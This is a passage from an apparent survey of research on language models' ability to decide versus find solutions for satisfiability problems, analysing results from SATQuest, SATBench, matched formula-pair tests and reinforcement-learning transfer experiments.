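A search answer can be up to 16 digits long, so models could lose some points by giving malformed answers. For most models, this explains very little. Six of the nine gave well-formed answers to at least 95 percent of the search questions in every format, and R1 and QwQ-32B did so for at least 99 percent. The gaps for R1 and QwQ-32B on satisfiable formulas are far larger than the 1 percent or less they could have lost to malformed answers.

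GPT-4.1 gave malformed answers more often, in between 4 and 14 percent of search tasks. The rate was highest for the negated story, where it recognised 66 percent of satisfiable formulas and found solutions for 36 percent. If its malformed answers had been right as often as the others, it would have found solutions for about 42 percent. Even if all of them had been right, it would have found solutions for 50 percent, still 16 points below its recognition rate.

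Formatting was a major problem only for the R1-trained Qwen 7B. Between 36 and 70 percent of its search answers were malformed, but so were between 16 and 46 percent of its one-digit answers on satisfiable formulas, so long answers cannot be the only cause. These figures do not count cases in which a model works out a correct assignment but writes one digit wrong in a string of the right length.

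Zhao and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 classify the errors of three reasoning models on 20 of the pairs, and a human expert checked a tenth of its labels. On the search form, the most common label was "fabricated execution", which includes claims that a clause is satisfied when it is not. Claude applied it to 10 percent of o3-mini's replies, 60 percent of QwQ-32B's and 65 percent of R1's. The last two figures are puzzling because QwQ-32B was wrong on only 15 percent of these questions in the main results, and R1 on 24 percent. Either Claude also labelled replies that reached a correct answer, or the audited replies were much worse than those in the main run. The audit is therefore weak evidence of how often this error causes a wrong solution. It did not cover the decision form.

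### Training on one task and testing on another

If deciding and finding draw on the same ability, training a model on one should improve the other. Zhao and colleagues used SATQuest to train models by reinforcement learning. They generated 3,000 new pairs with three to eight variables and densities from 2.1 to 4.0. At each of 500 steps, the model wrote 16 replies to each problem. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, with a small bonus for following the format. Training then made the replies that scored above the average of the 16 more likely.

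SATQuest first trained three copies of Qwen2.5 7B: one on the search form in logical notation, one on the search form as a story, and one on MaxSAT in logical notation. It then repeated the experiment with the 14B model and added a copy trained on the search form in both formats. The table shows the 14B model's accuracy in percent, averaged over eight runs.

| Training task | Search, logical notation | Search, story | MaxSAT, logical notation |
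|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12.9 | 4.4 | 12.9 |
| search, logical notation | 70.8 | 0.6 | 17.1 |
| search, story | 12.0 | 11.3 | 14.2 |
| MaxSAT, logical notation | 41.5 | 1.3 | 46.3 |
| search, both formats | 64.4 | 10.5 | 22.0 |

Zhao and colleagues report "asymmetric" transfer between MaxSAT and search. Training on MaxSAT raised the search score by 28.7 points, about half the gain from training on search itself. Training on search raised the MaxSAT score by only 4.1 points, about an eighth of the gain from training on MaxSAT.

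The definitions of the two tasks suggest why. In a satisfiable formula, the assignment that satisfies the most clauses satisfies all of them, so any method for MaxSAT also solves the search form. A method for the search form can stop as soon as every clause holds. The MaxSAT test uses the unsatisfiable formula in each pair, so the clauses never all hold and the model has to judge when no better assignment exists.

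Search training also improved results on formulas larger than those used in training. The 14B model's training formulas had at most eight variables, and only 60 of the 140 test formulas are that small. It scored 70.8 percent after training, so even if it solved all 60, it must also have solved about 39 of the 80 larger ones. Before training, it solved about 18 of the 140.

It did not carry over to other formats. Training in logical notation lowered the score on the story format from 4.4 to 0.6 percent, and the 7B model barely improved on the machine format. Training on the story format helped little, probably because the untrained model solved so few stories that it seldom earned a reward. Outside SATQuest, the 14B models gained 2 to 4 points on a set of school-level mathematics problems. Zhao and colleagues also report consistent improvement on the AIME 2024 competition, but those scores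 ranged from 20.8 to 25.8 percent, compared with 24.2 before training, and the differences are within the variation between runs.

None of these experiments trained a model on yes/no answers or measured its yes/no answers after training, so they cannot show whether training on search improves decisions more than training on decisions improves search. The effect of search training on decisions is also hard to predict. A model that finds more solutions should recognise more satisfiable formulas, but because it was trained only on formulas that have a solution, it might also become more inclined to answer "yes" to unsatisfiable ones.

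The closest evidence on the opposite direction, from yes/no training to solution finding, is in *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026), which trained Qwen3.5 9B on yes/no puzzles from SATBench. A correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost slightly more than 1 point, so guessing lost points on average. The model could earn up to 1 more point for translating the puzzle into an equivalent formula. Its score on Enigmata, a separate set of solution-finding puzzles, rose from 33.9 to 59.9 percent. A comparison model that earned no reward for the formula reached 47.9 percent.

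The model could write and run programs that called conventional solvers, which limits what this apparent transfer from deciding to finding shows. For both tasks, it had to turn a puzzle into constraints, and the solver could then do the search. Sun and Meel had also prepared the model with worked examples, some of which asked for solutions rather than yes/no answers. Their result shows that practice at using a solver on yes/no puzzles carries over to puzzles that ask for a solution, but it leaves open whether the same would happen without a solver.

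## SATBench: correct labels with faulty solutions

SATQuest's separate prompts measure how often a model succeeds at each task, but not whether it had a solution when it answered "yes" to a particular problem. In SATBench, a set of story puzzles that Wei and colleagues released in 2025, the model gives its verdict and reasons in the same reply, so the two can be checked together. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly labelled 83 percent of the satisfiable puzzles, but only about 56 percent of those correct labels came with a valid solution. The exact share is uncertain, partly because another language model marked the solutions.

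### From a formula to a puzzle

Each of the 2,100 puzzles starts as a formula with clauses of up to three literals. On average, a formula has 35.8 variables and 20.6 clauses, and the finished puzzle runs to 555 words. GPT-4o invents a setting, gives each variable a meaning in it and turns each clause into a condition. In one example, the musicians Alice, Bob and Carol each choose whether to perform in jazz, rock, both or neither. Let A mean that Alice performs in jazz, B that Bob performs in jazz, and C that Carol performs in rock. The formula is:

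C ∧ (¬B ∨ A) ∧ ¬A ∧ (¬C ∨ B)

The puzzle states these four conditions in words, and the question is whether they can all be met at once. They can't, because Carol must perform in rock, so Bob must perform in jazz. Alice must then perform in jazz too, which the third condition forbids.

GPT-4o then compares the conditions with the clauses, and the researchers discard any puzzle with an extra or missing condition. A language model also translates the story back into a formula, and a solver tests whether the new formula has the same status as the original. This check can miss a mistranslation that leaves the status unchanged. The researchers also inspected 100 puzzles by hand, found no faults in the settings, and judged 97 percent of the translations accurate.

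The prompt requires the model to propose a valid assignment if the puzzle is satisfiable, or otherwise to explain why some of the conditions conflict. The reply must end with the label "SAT" or "UNSAT".

### Accuracy of the labels

Wei and colleagues tested 22 models, all from spring 2025 or earlier. The table gives label accuracy in percent for seven of them. Easy puzzles have 4 to 19 clauses, medium ones 20 to 30 and hard ones 31 to 50. The last column is the unweighted average of the other six.

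| Model | Easy: satisfiable | unsatisfiable | Medium: satisfiable | unsatisfiable | Hard: satisfiable | unsatisfiable | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 97.0 | 98.2 | 97.1 | 88.1 | 91.1 | 65.0 | 89.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 94.8 | 98.2 | 87.6 | 89.5 | 71.4 | 83.6 | 87.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.6 | 97.5 | 85.2 | 83.3 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 84.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.4 | 93.8 | 78.1 | 63.3 | 82.5 | 42.1 | 74.7 |
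| QwQ-32B | 92.5 | 84.1 | 77.1 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 46.4 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5 | 54.3 | 82.4 | 27.1 | 81.1 | 18.9 | 58.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1 | 42.3 | 81.9 | 12.9 | 89.3 | 13.2 | 53.6 |
| Average of all 22 | 82.4 | 70.1 | 72.5 | 45.6 | 67.3 | 39.3 | 62.9 |

SATBench is too harsh in describing o4-mini's 65.0 percent accuracy on hard unsatisfiable puzzles as close to the random baseline of 50 percent. o4-mini called 91.1 percent of the hard satisfiable puzzles satisfiable, but at most 35.0 percent of the hard unsatisfiable ones, and guessing would not produce this 56-point difference. GPT-4o does seem to guess on hard puzzles, since its error rate on the unsatisfiable ones, 81.1 percent, equals the share of satisfiable ones that it called satisfiable. Averaged over all 22 models, the difference between these two rates falls from about 52 points on easy puzzles to 18 on medium and 7 on hard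 ones.

In the published version, Wei and colleagues list "satisfiability bias" among the models' systematic failures, along with inconsistency and overlooked conditions. The bias is clear in Claude and the two GPT-4o models, but R1 and V3 were right more often on hard unsatisfiable puzzles than on hard satisfiable ones.

The difficulty levels also need some caution, because they depend only on the number of clauses. *Beyond Clause Count* tested language models on Tseitin formulas, which encode odd-or-even conditions on a network, and found large differences in difficulty between families with the same number of clauses. In SATBench, more clauses also make the text longer, which may partly explain the decline.

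### How GPT-4o marked the solutions

For five of the strongest models, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o assess the reasoning behind each correct label. On a satisfiable puzzle, GPT-4o receives the original formula and the meaning of each variable. It works out which value the reply gives to each variable, treating any unmentioned variable as false, and then evaluates every clause.

The musicians' puzzle becomes satisfiable if one drops the third condition, that Alice does not perform in jazz. The only solution then has A, B and C all true. Suppose a model replies that Carol performs in rock, Bob performs in jazz and Alice performs in neither genre, and labels the puzzle satisfiable. The label is correct, but the second condition fails:

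| Condition | Clause | Values of the literals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carol performs in rock | C | true | holds |
| Either Bob does not perform in jazz, or Alice does | ¬B ∨ A | false, false | fails |
| Either Carol does not perform in rock, or Bob performs in jazz | ¬C ∨ B | false, true | holds |

A reply that didn't mention Alice would get the same mark, because GPT-4o would set A to false. That reply would be incomplete but would contain no errors.

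On an unsatisfiable puzzle, GPT-4o receives a minimal set of conflicting clauses from a solver and judges whether the model's explanation captures the contradiction.

### Valid reasons behind correct labels

In the next table, the first two figures for each kind of puzzle are percentages of all puzzles of that kind. The third is the second divided by the first, which is the share of correct labels that had valid support.

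| Model | Satisfiable: correct label | with valid solution | share valid | Unsatisfiable: correct label | with valid explanation | share valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 84.5 | 70.3 | 83 | 90.3 | 82.1 | 91 |
| o4-mini | 95.0 | 73.2 | 77 | 83.6 | 74.1 | 89 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 83.1 | 63.3 | 76 | 85.0 | 71.1 | 84 |
| QwQ-32B | 76.9 | 51.9 | 67 | 60.7 | 52.4 | 86 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.0 | 46.1 | 56 | 66.4 | 61.1 | 92 |

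All five models justified a correct "unsatisfiable" answer more reliably than a correct "satisfiable" one. Wei and colleagues highlight Claude, whose score falls by 36.9 points on satisfiable puzzles when the solution must also be valid, but by 5.3 points on unsatisfiable ones. They conclude that models tend to answer "satisfiable" without verifying an assignment.

The division assumes that SATBench's figures for valid reasoning are shares of all puzzles. SATBench describes them as drops from label accuracy, which supports this reading. If they were already shares of the correctly labelled puzzles, the figures for satisfiable puzzles would still be lower for every model, but by less than one point for QwQ-32B and o4-mini. Wei and colleagues' project page gives slightly different results. The share of valid solutions is 1 to 4 points higher for each model, and the figures for unsatisfiable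 puzzles are the same.

The share of valid solutions is the probability that a model gives a valid witness, given that the puzzle is satisfiable and the model labeled it satisfiable. SATBench never asks a plain yes/no question, so this share doesn't compare two prompts, and the results don't show how the models would answer such a question. Requiring a valid solution in the same reply can only lower the score.

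The share of correct labels with valid solutions also depends on how often a model answers "yes". o4-mini solved 73.2 percent of the satisfiable puzzles and R1 solved 70.3 percent, but o4-mini had the lower share because it labeled many more puzzles satisfiable without solving them. The share therefore makes R1 look better at finding solutions, although R1 found slightly fewer.

A tendency to answer "satisfiable" may also explain part of the contrast with unsatisfiable puzzles. A model with this tendency will usually answer "unsatisfiable" only after finding a contradiction, so most of its correct "unsatisfiable" labels will have good reasons behind them. The marking standards also differ, since one wrong value can invalidate an assignment to dozens of variables, while an explanation of unsatisfiability can pass if it "meaningfully reflects" the cause of the contradiction, which may involve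 only a few conditions.

### Whether an unsupported "yes" carries information

A model might detect that a puzzle has a solution without being able to find it. If so, it should answer "yes" more often on satisfiable puzzles it can't solve than on unsatisfiable ones it can't refute. The published figures allow a rough test. Claude gave no valid solution for 53.9 percent of the satisfiable puzzles, and it labelled 68 percent of those "satisfiable" (36.9 of the 53.9 points). It gave no valid explanation for 38.9 percent of the unsatisfiable puzzles, and it labelled 86 percent of those "satisfiable" (33.6 of the 38.9 points).

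| Model | "Yes" to unsolved satisfiable puzzles | "Yes" to unrefuted unsatisfiable puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 81% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 52% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 48% | 54% |
| QwQ-32B | 52% | 83% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68% | 86% |

Only o4-mini said "yes" clearly more often when a solution existed. For the other four models, an unsupported "yes" was no evidence that the puzzle had a solution. The right-hand column is an upper limit because a missing label also counts as an error. GPT-4o's marking mistakes affect both columns. For example, if GPT-4o rejected some of o4-mini's valid solutions, those answers would count here as correct "yes" answers without a solution, and part of o4-mini's apparent intuition would be ordinary problem solving.

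### Errors in the marking

The researchers checked GPT-4o's assessments on a sample of 100 puzzles and found 93 percent of them correct. GPT-4o's most common mistake was to extract only part of an assignment and then reject a sound reply, which made solutions look less reliable than they were.

As an extreme case, suppose that half the sample consisted of satisfiable puzzles and that all seven errors were valid solutions that GPT-4o had rejected. The true share of valid solutions would then be about 14 points higher. Claude would rise to about 70 percent and QwQ-32B to about 82, still below their figures for unsatisfiable puzzles, but R1, o4-mini and V3 would do better on satisfiable puzzles than on unsatisfiable ones. Claude's shortfall is therefore fairly secure, but the general claim that solutions are less reliable than refutations depends on how accurate the marking was.

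Translation errors can also make a good solution fail, because the model solves the story but GPT-4o checks the solution against the original formula. In one puzzle, the formula required Dr. Brown to have project 1 if Dr. Brown had project 0, but the story required this if Dr. Brown did *not* have project 0. A model that gave Dr. Brown only project 0 would satisfy the story and violate the formula. Such cases are too rare to explain the results if the 3 percent error rate refers to puzzles, but if it refers to single conditions, nearly half of puzzles with 20 conditions would contain an error.

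A program could do most of this marking. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that accepts an assignment only if it covers every variable and satisfies every clause. Models answer SATBench puzzles in the terms of the story, but the prompt could ask for a list of true and false statements in fixed wording, which a program could convert into an assignment. If the list is incomplete, a solver could check whether any values for the missing variables would complete the solution. This would distinguish a reply that leaves out Alice from one that gives her the wrong value.

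It would also help to know how many clauses each invalid solution violated. A random assignment violates about one in eight three-literal clauses, or two to three in a puzzle with 20 such clauses. A solution that violates only one clause out of 50 probably comes from a mistake near the end of a real search.

### Sparse formulas and the default answer

SATBench formulas average about 0.58 clauses per variable. At that density, nearly all random 3-SAT formulas are satisfiable. SATBench still has many unsatisfiable formulas because some of its clauses have fewer than three literals and because Wei and colleagues set the proportion of satisfiable formulas in advance. In their published example settings, that proportion is one half.

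A minimal contradiction always has more clauses than variables, like the musicians' four conditions on three variables. In a puzzle with 36 variables and 21 clauses, a minimal contradiction can therefore involve at most 20 of the variables. A model that misses this part of the puzzle has little other evidence of a conflict, so "satisfiable" is a natural default. Always giving that answer would score only 50 percent on a balanced set, so the low ratio of clauses to variables doesn't inflate the overall scores. But it may inflate label accuracy on satisfiable puzzles and lower the share of correct "satisfiable" labels that come with valid solutions.

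Low density can't be the only cause of the bias, since Zhang and colleagues found it in random 3-SAT with 75 variables at densities from 3.5 to 5.5. In Sourav and Balwani's tests, at the levels where Llama3-70B solved only some of the satisfiable formulas, it gave a complete but false claim of satisfiability for 80 percent of the unsatisfiable ones. The rate was even higher when the prompt's framing put pressure on the model.

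### The same comparison with a program as judge

Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, asked models for a verdict and an assignment and checked the assignments by program. They made their puzzles from 2-SAT formulas, using fixed templates to turn each clause into a sentence. In one family of formulas, all of them satisfiable, most variables must equal some other variable or its negation. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, then the percentage of valid assignments, for ten formulas in six wordings each.

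| Clauses | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 / 83.3 | 100 / 91.7 | 100 / 1.7 |
| 15 | 100 / 46.7 | 100 / 53.3 | 98.3 / 0 |
| 20 | 100 / 50.0 | 100 / 63.3 | 96.7 / 0 |
| 50 | 100 / 8.3 | 98.3 / 8.3 | 93.3 / 0 |

GPT-4o's marking therefore does not fully explain the correct verdicts with faulty solutions. Llama's assignments were no better than chance even on the smallest formulas, where five pairs of variables must match, so random values would succeed about 3 percent of the time. It also called 88.3 percent of unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable, so its near-perfect verdicts are almost no evidence of its ability. GPT-OSS was better at telling the two kinds of formula apart, and recognised 56.7 percent of unsatisfiable formulas with 50 clauses.

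GPT-OSS's assignments could be mostly right even though only 8.3 percent were fully valid. A formula with 50 clauses fixes about 25 variables in relation to others, and a model that got each one right nine times out of ten would produce a fully valid assignment only 7 percent of the time. The shortfall also varies with the structure of the formula. In another family, whose formulas force some variables to a fixed value and constrain the others loosely, GPT-OSS gave valid assignments for 83.3 percent of formulas with 100 clauses.

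Es-sebbani and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the clauses as short spy, heist and detective stories. Accuracy was about 25 points lower than with the templates, although a check of each story showed that nearly all preserved the logic. SATBench's conditions are plainer than these stories, but a language model wrote them too, so some of the faulty solutions may come from misreading a condition rather than from a failed search.

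## Matched formula pairs as a test of yes/no answers

A model that answers "satisfiable" by default looks accurate on any test with enough satisfiable formulas. In a July 2026 study of 12 models and more than 2,700 3-SAT formulas, Zhang and colleagues measured this yes-bias and then built a test in which it gives no advantage. The test uses matched pairs, each with one satisfiable formula and one nearly identical unsatisfiable formula. With 25 or more variables, every model except GPT-5 was right about half the time, no better than guessing. GPT-5 classified both formulas correctly in 79 percent of pairs with 25 variables and 35 percent of pairs with 50 variables, though most of the 50-variable runs never finished.

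### Random formulas with 75 variables

For the first test, the researchers generated 320 unpaired random formulas with 75 variables at each of five densities (3.5, 4.0, 4.5, 5.0 and 5.5) and labelled them with MiniSat. All the formulas at 3.5 were satisfiable, and nearly all at the highest densities were unsatisfiable. The researchers tested four versions of Claude, two DeepSeek models and six OpenAI models.

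Most of them labeled nearly every formula satisfiable at every density, so their accuracy was close to 100 percent at a density of 3.5 and close to zero from 5.0 upwards.

Four models departed from this pattern. GPT-5 gave fewer "satisfiable" verdicts as density rose, but the decline started later and was more gradual than the actual decline in satisfiable formulas. OpenAI's o1, an earlier reasoning model, tended to answer "unsatisfiable", so it did worse than the others at a density of 3.5 and better than most from 5.0. The other two, DeepSeek's reasoning model and GPT-3.5 Turbo, had F1 scores of around 50 percent on unsatisfiable formulas. Where every formula is unsatisfiable, that score means a model recognised about a third of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from 2023 and is not a reasoning model, so irregular guessing may be enough to produce such a score.

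The prompt also asked for the number of choices and conflicts in the search. For a solver, the median number of choices peaks near the threshold. The models' reported numbers mostly stayed low or moved erratically. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku reported a pronounced rise, and its verdicts did not follow the change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the numbers do not reflect a search like a solver's. That seems right, but the models may still have searched, because a model can try several assignments without counting them.

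### Unsatisfiable formulas at low density

In the second test, the researchers collected unsatisfiable formulas at densities where most random formulas are satisfiable, so density gave a model no reason to answer "unsatisfiable". They generated formulas at densities from 3.5 to 4.0, discarded the satisfiable ones, and kept 70 at each of 13 sizes between 5 and 140 variables.

Accuracy fell as the formulas grew, with sharp drops starting at 25 variables. GPT-5, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek's reasoning model did best. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised almost none of the larger formulas.

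Every formula in this test is unsatisfiable, so a model that always answered "unsatisfiable" would score 100 percent. The first test has the opposite weakness at low density. o1's tendency to answer "unsatisfiable" probably raised its score here. To distinguish that tendency from skill, the researchers needed satisfiable formulas that looked the same.

### Making a pair with one edit

They made each satisfiable partner from one of these unsatisfiable formulas. A program tried three kinds of edit in order and stopped as soon as MiniSat found the result satisfiable:

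1. Flip one literal in a randomly chosen clause, so that x becomes ¬x or the reverse.
2. Replace one literal with another variable.
3. Delete one clause.

The smallest example starts with all eight possible clauses on the variables a, b and c. Each clause excludes a different assignment, so the formula has no solution. Flipping the first literal of (a ∨ b ∨ c) gives (¬a ∨ b ∨ c), which the formula already contains. The assignment with all three variables false is then no longer excluded and becomes the only solution.

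Pan and colleagues had already used matched pairs in 2024 to test their own transformers. The two formulas in each pair differed by a single literal, and their densities ranged from 4.1 to 4.4.

The order of the edits matters less than it seems, because the second and third can succeed on a clause only if the first would have succeeded too. If changing one clause makes an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable, every solution of the new formula violates the old clause. All three of the old clause's literals are then false, so flipping any one of them satisfies the clause. Flipping a literal therefore leaves the same solutions as deleting the clause, and replacing a literal leaves the same solutions or fewer.

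Pair scores depend on careful checking as well as search, because any solution to the satisfiable formula violates exactly one clause of its partner. With 25 variables and a density of 3.75, a formula has about 94 clauses. A model could find a solution to the satisfiable formula, check 93 of its partner's clauses correctly, overlook the one that differs, and call both formulas satisfiable. Overlooked clauses were one of the faults that Hazra and colleagues found in R1's chains of thought.

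The edit probably makes solutions scarce. An ordinary random formula of this size has about 119 satisfying assignments on average. In an edited formula, every solution must give the same values to the three variables of the old clause, which is not true of most random formulas with many solutions. In Žnidarič's experiments with single-solution formulas, running times rose as density fell, which suggests that formulas with few solutions and low density are hard for solvers. If the same holds for language models, finding a solution is harder on these pairs than on ordinary satisfiable formulas of the same density, and a decision-search gap measured on them would not apply to random 3-SAT in general. Counting the solutions of each edited formula with a program such as D4 would show how scarce they are.

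Matching also does not control how hard the unsatisfiable formula is to refute. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (2026) distinguishes a formula's density from how hard it is to prove unsatisfiable, which it estimates from the number of conflicts the solver Glucose meets. Random unsatisfiable formulas at a density of about 6 cause few conflicts at the sizes tested, while a family at about 2.67, built from parity constraints on a graph, is hard to refute. Two sets of pairs with the same size and density could therefore give different pair scores.

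### Pair scores from 5 to 75 variables

Each size has 70 pairs, and a model's pair score is the share of pairs in which it classified both formulas correctly. If the model's recall is r₁ on satisfiable formulas and r₂ on unsatisfiable ones, its pair score lies between max(0, r₁ + r₂ − 1) and min(r₁, r₂).

Pair scores were close to 100 percent for the smallest formulas and fell steadily as the number of variables rose. With 25 or more variables, the conventional models mostly scored below 20 percent. Accuracy was around 50 percent for every model except GPT-5.

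Zhang and colleagues treat the pair score as a better guide than accuracy, because 50 percent accuracy could be mistaken for half-competence. They also note that the reasoning models had higher pair scores than the conventional ones. But the two statistics need to be read together. If a model's accuracy is exactly 50 percent, it must get both formulas in a pair wrong as often as it gets both right. Getting both wrong means calling the satisfiable formula unsatisfiable and its partner satisfiable. A model with 50 percent accuracy and a pair score of 20 percent therefore gets both formulas wrong in another 20 percent of the pairs.

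Among models with accuracy near 50 percent, a higher pair score mainly means that a model gave different answers to the two formulas more often. A model with a strong bias toward yes seldom does this, so its pair score is low. The reasoning models' lead at these sizes is therefore weak evidence of skill unless their accuracy was also clearly above 50 percent. At 55 percent accuracy, for example, the share of pairs with both answers right would be 10 percentage points higher than the share with both wrong.

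By contrast, chance can't explain GPT-5's 79 percent with 25 variables. Even if it got all the remaining pairs backwards, it was right 58 percentage points more often than backwards. With 70 pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 68 to 87 percent.

### The runs that timed out

The researchers left GPT-5's 50-variable result off their chart because only about 20 percent of the runs finished. A pair counts as correct only if the model answers both formulas, so the pair score could not have exceeded about 20 percent if unfinished runs had counted as wrong. The reported 35 percent must therefore exclude unfinished runs.

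If this extra run also used 70 pairs, at most 14 of them had answers to both formulas, and a score of 35 percent means about five correct pairs. The 95 percent confidence interval for five out of 14 is roughly 16 to 61 percent, which includes the 25 percent expected from coin tosses. Five correct pairs would be 7 percent of all 70.

The finished runs were also probably the easier ones. GPT-5 might have solved fewer of the unfinished ones, or it might have solved many of them with more time. So the fall from 79 to 35 percent shows that 50 variables was too many for GPT-5 under the researchers' time limit, but it doesn't measure how the model's reasoning changes with problem size.

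The same problem may affect the first test, in which GPT-5 answered formulas with 75 variables. Zhang and colleagues do not say what share of those runs finished. If that share was also small, GPT-5's response to density could come from an unrepresentative sample.

Other gaps in the data make the curves hard to compare. The researchers ran o1 and DeepSeek's reasoning model on pairs with 75 variables but not 60, and most other models on 60 but not 75, largely to save money.

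### A prompt that discourages working

The prompt tells the model to solve the formula step by step, but then to output only the requested items "with no extra explanation". A reasoning model can follow both instructions by working in a separate chain of thought. A conventional model has no separate chain of thought, so if it follows the second instruction, it must give its yes/no answer almost immediately, which probably leaves too little computation even for 2-SAT.

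Part of the difference between reasoning and conventional models may therefore come from the instruction about output. Hazra and colleagues asked models to show their work. Running the conventional models on the same pairs with that instruction would show how much accuracy they lost without it.

The order of the items may matter too. The verdict comes first, then the counts of choices and conflicts, then the values of the variables. A conventional model that skips the working therefore gives any verdict of "satisfiable" before it writes a single value, and it has to report two counts from a search it hasn't written out. This doesn't change the formulas' labels, but a plain yes/no prompt with room to work could produce different pair scores.

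### Pairs from 2-SAT

A low score on 3-SAT could mean that a model can't reason about clauses at all, or only that the search is too long. Zhang and colleagues repeated the paired test on 2-SAT to separate these explanations. They used the same prompts and 70 pairs at each of five sizes from 5 to 50 variables.

A clause with two literals works as a pair of rules. For example, (¬a ∨ b) means that if a is true, b must be true, and if b is false, a must be false. To decide a 2-SAT formula, one follows these rules from literal to literal. The formula is unsatisfiable if some variable's truth leads to its falsehood and its falsehood leads back to its truth, as in:

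(¬a ∨ b) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬a) ∧ (a ∨ c) ∧ (¬c ∨ a)

If a is true, then b must be true, which makes a false. If a is false, then c must be true, which makes a true. A respondent can find such a contradiction without trying combinations of values.

GPT-5 kept a high pair score up to 50 variables. DeepSeek's reasoning model did well on small formulas but became unstable at 25 variables. Claude Opus 4 failed on almost all pairs with more than ten variables because it called most unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable.

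For GPT-5, the contrast with 3-SAT suggests that search was the main obstacle, since the model could follow the logic of 50 variables when it didn't have to guess. But 2-SAT formulas are also much shorter. With 50 variables, a 2-SAT formula near its threshold density of about 1 contains about 100 literals, while a 3-SAT formula at a density of 3.75 contains more than 560. To separate the effects of search and length, an experimenter could pad the 2-SAT formulas with harmless clauses until they were as long as the 3-SAT formulas.

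Es-sebbani and colleagues found that longer 2-SAT formulas are difficult for other reasoning models. Their unsatisfiable formulas contain a loop of rules like the one above. As the number of clauses rose from 10 to 100, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on these formulas fell from 95 to 40 percent, and Qwen3-Next-80B's fell from 98 to 77 percent.

### Do higher pair scores mean more valid solutions?

Zhang and colleagues asked models for an assignment whenever they answered "satisfiable", so they could have measured the decision-search gap on their pairs. They write that the pair score correlates with witness validity, the rate at which a model's assignments satisfy the formula. But they report no correlation coefficient and include no chart of valid assignments, so the strength of the correlation is unclear.

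A correlation would also be easy to misread because both measures fall as formulas get larger. Results pooled across sizes would correlate even if the measures were otherwise unrelated. A more direct check would be to count, among the pairs a model classified correctly, how many of its "satisfiable" verdicts came with a valid assignment.

SATQuest is a partial substitute, because Zhao and colleagues report both a pair score and a solution score for nine models. When the problems are written in logical notation, the two scores have a correlation of about 0.96 across models. Much of this correlation arises because the strong models score far higher than the weak ones on both measures. The relation disappears among the four strongest models. R1 had the highest pair score, 78 percent, but found the fewest solutions, while o3-mini had the lowest pair score, 63 percent, but found the most.

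The link is looser in the 2-SAT results of Es-sebbani and colleagues. Their satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas are not matched, but if success on the two kinds is independent, multiplying the two recalls estimates how often a model would judge both a satisfiable and an unsatisfiable formula correctly. All figures in the table are percentages for formulas with 50 clauses, and those for satisfiable formulas are averages over three families.

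| Model | Unsatisfiable recognised | Satisfiable recognised | Estimated pair score | Valid assignments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 82 | 99 | 81 | 49 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 65 | 93 | 60 | 51 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 57 | 100 | 57 | 63 |
| QwQ-32B | 40 | 93 | 37 | 46 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12 | 97 | 11 | 28 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 89 | 3 | 53 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 0 | 77 | 0 | 36 |

The rank correlation between the last two columns is only about 0.36. Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model with 15 billion parameters, has an estimated pair score of 3 percent but gave valid assignments for about half of the satisfiable formulas.

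Unfinished replies explain part of this. The two Phi models had a limit of 16,384 tokens, half that of the others. On unsatisfiable formulas of all sizes, Phi-4-reasoning-plus answered "satisfiable" 20 percent of the time and "unsatisfiable" 32 percent of the time, so nearly half of its replies had no usable verdict. Llama almost always gave a verdict, and answered "satisfiable" 88 percent of the time. Both models would get a very low pair score, Phi-4-reasoning-plus largely because it ran out of tokens and Llama because of yes-bias.

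A low pair score is therefore poor evidence that a model can't find solutions. A high score is more informative about the model's yes/no answers, but Qwen3-Next recognised most formulas of both kinds and still gave a faulty assignment half the time.

### Results from 2026

The newest model with matched-pair results is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and newer tests cover only parts of the question. Recent reasoning models show a weaker yes-bias. In the February 2026 tests by Es-sebbani and colleagues, the six reasoning models called between 10 and 34 percent of unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable, compared with 88 percent for Llama. Open models still show the bias. In August 2026, Sourav and Balwani reported that OLMo models often gave complete but false claims of satisfiability.

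*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* tested how well six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, could find solutions to satisfiability problems and eight other kinds of puzzle, and accepted only solutions that a program had checked. The models did well on simple puzzles, but their accuracy fell rapidly, and often abruptly, beyond a level of complexity that varied by kind of puzzle. Longer reasoning did not reliably improve their accuracy. For satisfiability, the models only had to give an assignment, so the results don't show whether they would classify more matched pairs correctly than GPT-5 did.

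## Yes/no and solution forms of other NP-complete problems

The decision-search gap may be specific to logical formulas. Graph colouring, routing and packing problems are also NP-complete, so researchers can likewise ask a model whether a solution exists and ask it to find one. The results so far show no single pattern. One model called most unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable but called nearly every graph impossible to colour. Few experiments outside satisfiability ask for the yes/no answer and the solution in separate prompts, so most of the evidence on the gap is indirect.

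### Within a bound, and best of all

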